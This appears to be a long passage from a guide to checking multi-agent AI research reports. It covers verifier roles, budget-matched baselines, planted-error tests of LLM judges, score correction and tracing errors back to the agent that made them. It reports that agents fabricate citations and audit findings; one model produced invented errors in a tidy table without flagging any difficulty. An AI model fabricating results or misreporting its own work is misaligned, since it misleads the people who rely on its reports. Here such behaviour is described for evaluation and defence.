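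Eze responds by making the roles as different as possible. In VerifyAgent, an Advocate looks for support and a Skeptic looks for problems, and neither sees the other's work. If their claims are too similar (above 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the same direction in the model's representation of text), the system runs both again and forbids each to repeat the other's claims. An Arbitrator then decides each claim's status. Every supported claim needs a verbatim excerpt from a source, and a separate, smaller model compares the excerpt with the claim.

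In tests on 40 research hypotheses, the average similarity between the roles was 0.852, clearly lower than the 0.918 in an ordinary debate but still slightly above the system's own limit. The share of contested claims rose from 15.4% to 22.0%, although a single critic already reached 20.1%, and nobody checked whether the claims deserved to be contested. The rate of unsupported claims was 21.7%, compared with 25.9% for the single critic, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61). Eze's experiment therefore shows that prompts can make agents disagree more, but not that their disagreements remove more errors. He didn't test a team with different base models.

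### What a second verifier adds

Suppose a team's report contains 200 claims, 20 of them unsupported. Its verifier catches 60% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, and the orchestrator deletes everything flagged. This removes 12 unsupported claims and 9 sound ones, leaving 179 claims, 8 of them unsupported. Shared errors matter most when a team adds a second verifier, because it may miss the same 8 claims.

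A second verifier with the same error rates then checks what is left:

| | Claims left | Unsupported | Sound claims lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| One verifier | 179 | 8 | 9 |
| Two with independent errors | About 166 | About 3 | About 18 |
| Two with identical errors | 179 | 8 | 9 |

If the two verifiers' errors are independent, the second catches 60% of the 8 unsupported claims that the first missed. If their errors are identical, the second approves all 8 as well. Real pairs will usually fall in between. For example, a second verifier that misses 70% of what the first one missed would leave between 5 and 6 unsupported claims.

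Even when the verifiers' errors are independent, only about 5 of the roughly 13 claims the second verifier flags are unsupported, because it checks fewer unsupported claims than the first but almost as many sound ones. Deleting all 13 would remove more sound claims than unsupported ones, so it makes more sense to send the flagged claims to an agent or a person who can recheck the passage.

The 60% and 5% figures are assumptions, and the next section covers how to measure them. The team should also measure how often the second verifier catches errors that the first one missed, since two verifiers with high detection rates may still miss the same errors.

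### Debate, a critic or one agent with the same budget

A team of five agents uses more computing power than one agent, so a better result from the team doesn't show that the discussion helped. In an analysis of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one agent. In 53 of them, the team's lead disappeared when the single agent could give several answers and take a vote. In eight of the studies, the single agent did better on average when it could give several answers or had the same computing budget as the team. In the ninth, which used another kind of baseline, the team did better.

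In one of those studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A simple vote on five agents' answers raised average accuracy to 74.7%, but it fell to 71.5% after the agents debated. The vote also took less computation than the debate.

A fair comparison often has to give the single agent far more than one attempt per agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of single answers that cost as much as one debate:

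k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With five agents and two rounds, the agents make 10 attempts. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four answers, which makes 20 readings in total. If answers are as long as the prompt, each reading uses half as many tokens as an attempt, so k is 10 + 20 × 0.5, or 20.

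Tran and Kiela made the comparison with equal budgets for "thinking tokens", the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. They tested questions that require several facts in sequence. Each system had to divide the same budget among its agents. These are averages over four models and two sets of questions:

| System | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
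| Two debaters who criticize each other | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic | 36.3% | 36.5% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, no system had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. Token use wasn't equal, because some models didn't use their full budget. But the single agent used fewer thinking tokens than the teams, so the unequal use doesn't explain why it did so well.

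A vote can settle the short-answer questions in these tests, but it can't combine three 4,000-word reports. For long texts, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline in which several agents write independent drafts and another agent reads them all and writes the final version. Research agents also collect far more material than a short-answer question needs. Tran and Kiela predict from their theory that teams become more competitive when a single agent can no longer use its long context well. That is plausible for a team with dozens of sources, but the comparison above doesn't test it on reports.

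Giving agents different evidence doesn't guarantee a useful discussion. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, each agent had information that the others lacked, but after debating they still did worse than random guessing among four options. The agents also have to notice which facts matter, pass them on and interpret them correctly.

### How the roles fail

A verifier that routinely approves work is hard to notice because a report with no flags looks like a good report. One cause of routine approval is circular evidence, where the verifier checks an answer against the work that produced it. In a Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. The agent made a mistake in the ranking, and Luna, the model behind the verifier, checked the answer against that ranking and approved it. A verifier for the water report would repeat Luna's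 mistake if it checked a price against the researcher's notes instead of the contract. The verifier should receive the address of the saved source and fetch the passage itself.

Other agents object too much. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in which SAURON disagreed with people. In 48 of them, SAURON had read a criterion more strictly than the people had, often because of the criterion's literal wording or a single clause. A critic told to find five weaknesses will probably list five, even in a good report. It should be allowed to return an empty list, and for each objection it should identify the sentence at fault and what would settle it.

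A critic can also find the right problems but rank them badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compares an agent's reviews with human experts' reviews of the same research. The agent noticed many of the same limitations, but it listed the most damaging ones among many minor concerns as if they were similarly important. It also reliably rejected the poor drafts, but this is only weak evidence of good judgement, since a reviewer that rejects everything would do the same.

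Revisions can add errors of their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a threshold for debating agents that is also useful for claims:

p* = f / (f + b)

Here f is the share of wrong claims that a round of revision fixes, and b is the share of right claims that it makes wrong. If both stay constant, a round helps only while the share of right claims is below p*.

Suppose the verifier flags 60% of unsupported claims (f = 0.60) and 5% of sound ones (b = 0.05), and the writer repairs every unsupported claim it flags but spoils every sound one. Repairs and spoiled claims then balance when about 92% of the claims are sound (p*). The report starts at 90%, so the first round helps a little. It fixes 12 claims and spoils 9, leaving 17 unsupported claims instead of 20. More rounds can't raise the share of sound claims above 92%. If the report had started at 95%, the same round would have made it worse,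 fixing 6 claims and spoiling 9 or 10.

A real writer won't spoil every wrongly flagged claim. To keep b low, the writer should be able to reject a flag by pointing to a passage, and the verifier should check every sentence that changed. The orchestrator should also keep the previous draft so it can undo a revision that makes the report worse.

### Does the role earn its cost?

Testing whether a verifier or critic improves a team's work requires running the team with and without that role on the same budget. Suppose a team uses 1.4 million tokens per report without a verifier and 2 million with one. If the reports are better with the verifier, the reason may be the verifier or the 600,000 extra tokens. The version without a verifier should therefore also get 2 million tokens, to spend on more searches or on independent drafts for another agent to combine.

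Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a claim of improvement counts only if the alternative had at least as many resources, so the two budgets don't have to match exactly. If the version without the verifier does as well or better with the same resources or fewer, the test hasn't shown that the verifier is worth the resources it uses. The team should decide before the test which resources count, because equal tokens are not enough if one version makes twice as many searches.

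Both versions should answer the same questions, and the comparison should include runs that fail to produce a report. The judges, whether people or models, shouldn't know which version wrote which report, and the verifier under test shouldn't be one of them. The verifier has already had the chance to remove every error it can recognize, so it will find few in its own team's reports, even if many remain.

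## Measuring how often judges and verifiers are wrong

The invented team's verifier was assumed to catch 60% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. To measure such rates, a team has to test its verifier on claims that the team already knows to be sound or unsupported. An easy way to get these is to take sound claims and put an error into some of them.

### Planting errors in sound passages

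The test starts with passages that a person has checked against their sources and found accurate. The team plants one error in some of them and leaves the rest unchanged as controls. Without controls, a verifier that flags everything would get a perfect score. Each error should be one that an agent could plausibly make, and the edit should be small so that clumsy wording or a change in length doesn't give it away.

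The team then shuffles the altered and clean passages together and runs the verifier with its usual prompt, without telling it about the test. A catch should count only if the verifier names the planted fault, because it may flag the right passage for the wrong reason. An invented test with 50 planted errors and 100 controls might go like this:

| Planted error | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Changed figure | The company must replace 5% of the pipes a year (the contract gives 2%) | 9 of 10 |
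| Wrong source | A claim about metering cites the treatment contract | 8 of 10 |
| Dropped condition | The company may raise the price (the contract adds "after five years") | 5 of 10 |
| Stronger wording | The company "will" build a reservoir (the minutes have "hopes to") | 5 of 10 |
| Invented cause | The council dropped a demand "because" of a promise | 3 of 10 |

The verifier caught 30 of the 50 planted errors (60%) and flagged 5 of the 100 controls. The results by error type are more useful than the total. They show that this verifier is fairly good at catching wrong figures but poor at catching wrong causes, so a person should read every sentence that makes a causal claim. These rates are imprecise, though, because there were only ten errors of each type. Catching three out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

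The planted errors need checking too. For the benchmark in *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a language model made the edits. One changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound, and another swapped two citation numbers. Two annotators independently checked every pair of original and altered versions. They confirmed that the altered version had the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major fault. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86.

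### What agreement with people leaves out

A more common test of a model judge measures how often it agrees with people about which of two reports is better. But a judge can agree with people for the wrong reasons. Suppose one report is clearly better organized in 90 of 100 pairs, and experts choose it every time. A judge could agree with them on all 90 pairs by looking only at organization, without opening a source or catching any false claims.

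Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared LLM judges with experts on long texts. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 judging tasks. The texts average about 9,250 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and medical reviews. They tested eight judges in four settings: unaided, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both. The best combination of judge and setting, Qwen3-Max with references, agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time, and the average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%. Judges were marked wrong if they declared a tie where the experts had a preference, refused the task, or ran out of room for the text, which helps explain some of the scores well below 50%.

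Neither figure shows what the judges got wrong, so Chen and colleagues had to read individual cases to find out. In one, a chemist wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecules might point in any direction. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly made general points about the software, with only a few sentences on the problem of direction. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. A planted-error test could measure this weakness directly by cutting the sentences that answer the question and leaving the background.

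A judge's agreement with people is still worth measuring, because planted errors can't be used to test whether the judge recognizes a useful report. But agreement is the wrong measure for a verifier whose job is to find false claims.

### Why whole-report scores hardly move

The benchmark in *Time to REFLECT* has 472 pairs, each with a sound version and a version with one planted fault. In 140 pairs the fault is in an agent's reasoning, in 132 it is in the use of tools, and in 200 it is in the finished report. Fourteen judges scored the two versions separately. A judge was right only if it gave the sound version a strictly higher score. These are the results for six of them:

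| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Finished report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

No judge reached 55% in any group. These results can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin flip, because a tie counts as a failure here and a coin never produces one. Qwen3-32B was right on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it gave both versions the same score nearly every time. Each score was the average of a few ratings on a short scale, so ties are likely.

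Suppose a judge gives equal scores to 60 of 100 pairs and prefers the sound version in 30 of the other 40. With ties counted as errors, its accuracy is 30%, even though it favours the sound version three to one when the scores differ. The published figures don't separate ties from wrong preferences, so a figure below 50% suggests that the judge is insensitive to the fault but isn't evidence that it prefers the flawed version.

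Some of the planted faults are also very small. One changes "admits" to "admit" in a sentence about equations. A careful person rating a long report from 1 to 5 might well give both versions the same score. So the table shows that an overall score is a poor way to detect a single error. It is weaker evidence about whether these models would recognize the error if someone pointed them to the right paragraph.

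A second experiment comes closer to that question. Four judges scored only the altered step or the altered part of the report, using a rubric:

| Judge | Reasoning: whole trace | Reasoning: one step | Report: whole | Report: one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

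Every judge improved, most by about 17 points or more. But in the experiment, the judge was given the piece that contained the fault. In real use nobody knows which piece that is, so the judge has to check every piece and can raise a false alarm on each. Comparing two scores doesn't measure false alarms, because the judge never has to decide whether a single piece is acceptable.

Some faults are also harder for judges to see when they are given a text in small pieces. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at noticing shallow reflection and drift from the question when they read the whole text. A paragraph about water rates in another country may be sound by itself, and only someone who has the resident's question in mind will see that it doesn't belong.

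In *Time to REFLECT*, judges were most accurate when they saw both versions together and reasoned before answering, though this also cost more. Accuracy fell when a judge had to pick the sound version from a group with four to seven flawed ones, especially for long traces. This matters for teams that have a judge choose among several drafts.

### Judges that see a flaw and excuse it

The judges in that benchmark date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones are better. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested more recent models on 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. For each pair, a language model rewrote an experiment from a published machine-learning paper as a proposal of about 1,050 words, then made a second version with one flaw in its method, such as tuning one of the competing methods more than the other. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. Each judge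 saw every pair twice, once in each order, and had to choose the sounder design.

Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders on 77.9% of pairs, where random guessing would give 25%. Claude Fable 5 declined 7.8% of pairs and got 79.6% of the rest. Older models' choices depended much more on the order. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual presentations, but in both orders on only 43% of pairs. When models were right in just one order, it was usually when the sound design came first. Ebadian and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for this.

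In 92% of these half-successes, Opus 4.6 identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it was a flaw, according to another model that checked its reasoning. Opus 4.6 was therefore rarely guessing, yet it still chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. One model criticized leaving failed runs out of a success rate when it read the designs in one order, and praised the same choice when it read them in the other.

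The judges' excuses followed patterns, such as treating extra detail as rigour and common practice as proof of soundness. One judge noticed that the flawed design leaked information to the method under test, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. If judges of research reports have the same habit, they will treat a precise figure with a confident explanation, such as the invented report's "12%", more leniently than an honest "about 10%, though the sources differ".

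Opus 5's score of 77.9% may understate its accuracy, because some of the benchmark's items appear to be invalid. People with graduate training reviewed 210 items, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from this that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% interval, 81% to 91%). In most of the rejected items, the method had changed, but the reviewer thought the new version was a reasonable alternative. If Opus 5 was marked right by chance on between a quarter and a half of the invalid items, its accuracy on the valid ones would be about 82% to 87%. The builders had also removed items that some models found easy, which lowers the scores further.

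Other features of the test raise the judges' accuracy. A judge that sees two nearly identical designs only has to find the difference and decide which side is worse, whereas a real report doesn't come with a flawless version for comparison. When the models rated each design alone, from 0 to 100, they all did worse, by 4 to 19 points. Opus 5 fell to 68.8%. Ties earned half a point in this version, so chance level was 50%, unlike in *Time to REFLECT*. A team whose judge scores single reports should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure, and perhaps worse, since a real report can have several interacting faults.

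Hints in the prompt greatly improved accuracy on a set of 896 difficult pairs. Accuracy rose when the prompt disclosed that one design contained a planted flaw, and rose again when it named the type of flaw. This suggests asking a verifier "does this sentence claim a cause that the source doesn't give?" instead of "is this sentence sound?". But the hint was always true in that experiment. A verifier that gets the same question about 200 mostly sound claims may start to find invented causes in sound claims, and only clean controls will reveal that.

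### Searching a whole document

A verifier that receives a finished report has to find the errors before it can judge them. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find errors in 713 machine-learning papers, each with one planted error that undermines a central claim. Five models read each paper and could return up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, with the error among its ten passages in 39.1% of papers and among its top three in 19.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ten-passage rate, at 19.8%. A person who checked every passage GPT-5 returned, up to ten per paper, would therefore still miss the planted error in most papers.

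The errors were unusually hard to find because Xi and colleagues kept an error only if a fresh copy of the model that had written it tried to find it and failed. Human reviewers judged 90% of a sample of Gemini's errors and 97% of a sample of GPT-5's to be valid. The five models are also about a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.0 Pro had to find planted errors in 60 academic papers from a set of 150. Each paper in the set contained three planted errors: a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed, and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain".

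| How the papers arrived | Errors planted | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time (2 papers) | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| A batch of 7 and a batch of 3 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last group, the model's output mentioned no difficulty. It was a neat table of findings with page numbers and reasons, but many of the findings were invented. They included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", neither of which appears in any of the papers. The model had apparently picked up the pattern of the errors in the exercise and generated more that fit it.

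Parekh and colleagues describe this as a collapse under large batches, but their numbers don't fit that description well. The model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, and no more than 2 of 24 in any batch of eight. One extra paper can't plausibly explain such a drop. The model had to fetch the papers from web addresses, so it may have failed to open them and made up the results, a possibility Parekh and colleagues also raise. They also tested only one model, once in each condition. Under either explanation, a verifier should receive the text directly, and ordinary code should confirm that every passage it quotes appears in that text.

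Leaving out the batches of eight, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims. Twelve of each is a small sample, but if the difference is real, the model is worse at catching the more common error, since agents reverse claims far more often than they write absurd phrases.

### What planted errors miss

Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Parekh and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 benchmark built from 83 published papers with errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. No leading model of the time found more than 21.1% of these errors, and at most 6.1% of the problems a model reported were among them.

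Planted errors are also usually confined to one place and limited to what someone thought to plant. The worst fault in the invented water report may be that nobody looked at the clause on later price increases, and editing an existing sentence doesn't imitate that kind of omission very well. A test of whether the source supports a claim also doesn't cover errors in the source itself, such as the 12% price cut.

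A test can also give the wrong overall catch rate if its mix of errors differs from the mix in real work. The invented test had ten errors of each type, but suppose that in the team's real drafts 40% of errors are invented causes, 20% are dropped conditions, 20% are stronger wording, 10% are changed figures, and 10% are wrong sources. At the catch rates from the test, the verifier would find 49% of real errors instead of 60%. To learn the true mix, someone has to check a random sample of real claims by hand. The errors they find can also go into the next test.

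Passages used as error-free controls can contain real errors. In one of the single papers, Gemini reported six errors, none of them planted, and nobody established whether they were false alarms or real mistakes in the paper. A person should check every error reported in a control passage before counting it as a false alarm.

### Correcting a score for known errors

Once a team knows how often its verifier is wrong, it can correct the verifier's overall result. Let sensitivity be the share of sound claims that the verifier passes, and specificity the share of unsound claims that it fails. The claims it passes are a mixture of sound ones and unsound ones that it missed:

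observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share of sound claims gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. Some papers count a fault as the positive result, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity, so it helps to check a paper's definitions before using its numbers.

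The invented verifier has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. If it passes 89.5% of the claims in a 200-claim report, the formula gives 0.495 / 0.55, or 90%, as the share of claims that are sound. The correction is only half a percentage point because the 9 sound claims that the verifier wrongly flags nearly cancel the 8 unsound ones that it wrongly passes. Even so, a reader who relies on the passed claims will encounter those 8 unsound ones.

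If the verifier passes 70% of the claims in a worse report, the formula gives 0.30 / 0.55, or 54.5%. The errors no longer cancel, because there are many more unsound claims for the verifier to miss. About 36 of the 140 passed claims are unsound, roughly one in four. The formula corrects the pass rate, which is useful for comparing two versions of a team, but it can't identify which of the passed claims are unsound.

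Both error rates are estimates. With 30 catches out of 50, the true specificity could be from about 46% to 72%, which would put the corrected figure between 39% and 63% rather than at 54.5%. The mix of errors matters just as much, because the more realistic mix gives a specificity of 49%, which would lower the corrected figure to 43%.

For the better report, the uncertainty in sensitivity matters more. Passing 95 of 100 controls is consistent with a true pass rate of about 89% to 98%. At those limits, the corrected share is 101%, which is impossible, and 85%. A team should therefore add more clean controls if it expects mostly sound claims, and plant more errors if it expects many bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a method for dividing the test set between clean controls and planted errors to narrow the interval.

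*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this calculation to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two reviewers of the same paper made similar points, across 65,704 pairs of comments. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. To get a 95% interval, the researchers drew new samples of papers and new values of both error rates 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and kept the middle 95% of the results. They measured the error rates only on pairs that involved AI reviews and assumed that the same rates held between two human reviewers, which they call plausible but untested.

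The formula is unreliable when the verifier is weak. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that it assumes a judge that does better than random guessing, which here means passing sound claims more often than unsound ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If specificity were only 0.15, the denominator would be 0.10, and a one-percentage-point error in the observed share would become a ten-point error in the answer.

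A verifier that reports no faults may still have missed many. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a working commercial system that recognized about one in five kinds of fault and reported no faults in a whole batch of conversations. Zero divided by a detection rate of 0.2 is still zero, so no correction can recover what the judge missed. If the judge caught each fault independently with a probability of 20%, its report would be some evidence that faults were few, because 14 faults would all escape less than 5% of the time. But a judge that doesn't recognize a certain kind of fault will miss every instance of it, so there could be 14 or 400, and someone has to read a sample to estimate how many.

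The invented verifier flags 5% of sound claims by mistake, so if it suddenly passed all 200 claims in a report, the most likely explanation would be that it had stopped working.

### Setting up a judge on this evidence

A judge comparing two reports should see them in both orders, and a report should count as the winner only if the judge prefers it both times. Otherwise, the pair should be scored as a tie or sent to a person. Such pairs can be common. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 changed its preference in 55.6% of pairs of medical reviews when the order was swapped, and even Kimi-K2.6, one of the most consistent judges they tested, did so in 23.3%.

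The judge should receive claims and short passages one at a time, with the relevant source text, and can then read the whole report once to check for drift and contradictions. In *Time to REFLECT*, a rubric raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.9% when it judged single parts of a finished report, but had mixed effects on reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues found that rubrics improved agreement on research reports but lowered it on medical reviews, so it makes sense to run the planted-error test with and without the rubric.

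Every flag should include quotations of the sentence at fault and the passage that contradicts it, and every pass on an important claim should include quotations of the claim and the passage that supports it. Code can then check that both quotations exist, and a person can see in seconds whether they are relevant. Code should compare recorded numbers from the start, as in ARATest.

Taking the judge from a different model family than the writer is sensible, though the evidence for this is indirect. In the filtering stage of *FLAWS*, a fresh copy of the model that had written an error failed to find it about half the time, even though it was told there was one. Xi and colleagues didn't run other models at that stage, so those models might have missed the same errors. Ebadian and colleagues also leave open whether models judge their own work as reliably as others' work. The benchmarks do show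 that judges have different strengths. GPT-OSS-120B noticed 45.7% of the planted reasoning faults and 27.3% of the planted tool-use faults, while Claude Opus 4.7 noticed 19.3% and 53.0%. A team can use its own planted errors to choose two judges that miss different kinds of faults.

The test needs repeating whenever a model changes. On the same pairs of experiment designs, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in both orders 43% of the time and Opus 5 77.9%, so error rates measured on one are almost useless for predicting the other's. Changing the writer also matters, even if the verifier stays the same, because a new writer may make fewer mistakes with figures and more with causes. Putting the old rates in the formula would then give a result that looks precise but is based on the old writer's mix of mistakes. Each retest should include some newly planted errors, and the team should keep all planted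 errors, old and new, out of the verifier's prompts and training data. A model that trains on them may learn to recognize the style of the edits instead of the errors.

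## Tracing an error to the agent that made it

The citation check on the invented water report found that 70 of its 200 claims were unsupported. The resulting recall of 65% shows that the report needs work, but it doesn't identify which agent caused the problem. The researchers may have embellished their notes, or the writer may have dropped citations while shortening the notes. If the notes were already wrong when the writer received them, using a better writer won't help.

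### What rewriting does to a text

The searcher, a researcher and the writer each reword a claim before it reaches the water report. Each later agent usually sees only the previous agent's version, so it can't restore what was lost in earlier rewording.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured the damage when a single model keeps rewriting the same document. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, along with edits that a second instruction could reverse. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a new session. A perfect model would restore the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage without a reference answer. They wrote a separate comparison program for each field. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't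 lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it. When four of the models edited files with tools, they lost another 6 points on average.

The losses slowed, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the last. This may be because most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later edits repeated earlier ones and may have changed parts that were already damaged.

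A research team passes a claim on three or four times rather than twenty. After four edits, the three best models scored between 89% and 94%. Even the four-edit result is only loosely comparable, because these models had to keep a whole document intact, while a searcher is supposed to leave out most of a page. The experiment does show that models change content nobody asked them to change, and more than one agent in a research team can do this.

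### Testing an agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues find the agent that changed a claim by comparing each agent's output with its inputs, which they treat as correct. A researcher agent that accurately repeats a searcher agent's false summary therefore passes, because the searcher made the mistake. The comparison is also easier for the judge, which checks a sentence against a few notes instead of hundreds of web pages.

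The judge, GPT-5 mini, puts each sentence through up to four checks and stops at the first failure:

1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence, and code confirms that the passages are verbatim. If together they don't fully support the sentence, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It sets aside passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *reliance on uncited input*.
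3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is a *missing citation*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support the sentence, the error is an *incomplete citation*.

Verbatim excerpts get a simpler test of whether the full page supports them, because an excerpt can leave out necessary context.

Here, a "hallucination" is a sentence that goes beyond the agent's inputs, whether or not it is true. In one report on Japan, the orchestrator wrote about what consumers would pay for safer food and included details that weren't in its inputs. Some of them were on the cited page, so the model may have known them from its training.

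### Following one sentence back

The citation check found the claim "The company must replace 2% of the pipes a year and publish the results" only partly supported, because the cited supply contract does not require the company to publish the results. Tracing then starts with the last agent to handle the sentence and works backwards.

| Agent | What it received | What it wrote | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
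| Orchestrator | The writer's draft | The same sentence, citing the contract | Passes |
| Writer | "Company must replace 2% of pipes yearly and publish results", citing the contract | The sentence in the report, citing the contract | Passes |
| Researcher 1 | "The company must replace 2% of the pipes a year", from the contract, and "Councillors asked the company to publish the results", from the minutes | The note that the writer received | Fails: hallucination |

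The trace ends at the researcher because it changed a request into a duty. If every agent had passed, the trace would have ended at the saved page, and no agent would have been at fault.

Small changes to the example produce the other errors. If the minutes had recorded a real duty to publish, the researcher's note would have been accurate but incompletely cited. If the researcher had cited nothing and the writer had used the note anyway, the error would be the writer's. Under this method, each agent should ignore uncited material, so one agent's omission can count as the next agent's error.

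Hirsch and colleagues found similar chains in real reports by AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia. In one, a searcher wrote a summary with an invented commitment by the US Space Force to share tracking data through joint databases. The researcher repeated the claim with the web addresses the searcher had supplied, and the final report cited real articles that don't mention it. In another, the researcher made up a procedure, including commands, for scheduling the size of a computing cluster on Google's cloud. The orchestrator kept the citation to Google's documentation but reduced the procedure to a vague statement that such schedules exist, which is harder to catch because it sounds more careful.

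In a third chain, a researcher agent reported how much pension funds invest in infrastructure and cited an OECD report that doesn't support the figures. The agent had taken the figures from other documents it had read, so the note needed a different citation but could keep the same figures.

### Why the worst agent caused few of the final errors

The study used 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench and three open-source systems. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The researchers sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question and tested them locally, and they also traced the faulty sentences in the final reports. The table leaves out a few agents.

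| System | Agent | Model | Sampled sentences with an error | Share of final errors that began there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | Tavily search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | None |
| MS-Agent | Reporter (writes the draft) | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
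| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | None |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8% of what it wrote, more than twice the orchestrator's rate, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator. These figures are compatible because the researcher's error rate also counts errors in notes that never reached the report.

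A rough calculation shows how much the orchestrator's selection of notes could matter. Of 100 sentences in an AI-Q report that need a citation, about 41 fail. The orchestrator accounts for 35 of these failures, close to the 31 that its own error rate would predict. At that rate, it handled the other 69 or so sentences correctly. If it had taken those at random from the researcher's notes, about 49 would contain one of the researcher's errors, but the tracing found only about 6.

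The orchestrator must therefore have relied mostly on the sound parts of the notes or on something else, such as the plans and the list of verified sources it also received. Some local errors also turn out to be harmless because the cited page happens to support the claim.

The tracing rule also shifts blame towards the orchestrator because the trace stops at the first failed test. If the researcher and the orchestrator both damaged a claim, only the orchestrator gets the blame. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator failed so often that the trace rarely went further. Half of the researcher's sentences were also faulty, and some of those errors would probably surface if someone fixed the orchestrator. A developer needs both columns of the table to see this.

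Knowing the type of error is often more useful than knowing which agent made it. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, as did 99% of the errors by MS-Agent's orchestrator. MS-Agent's agents cite one another's notes by internal codes, and some of these codes end up in the final report, where readers can't tell what they refer to. A short program could probably replace many of them with the addresses of the sources behind the notes. TrajectoryKit has a much worse problem, since 95% of its final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Nobody would have noticed this problem from TrajectoryKit's RACE score for overall quality, which was still competitive with MS-Agent's.

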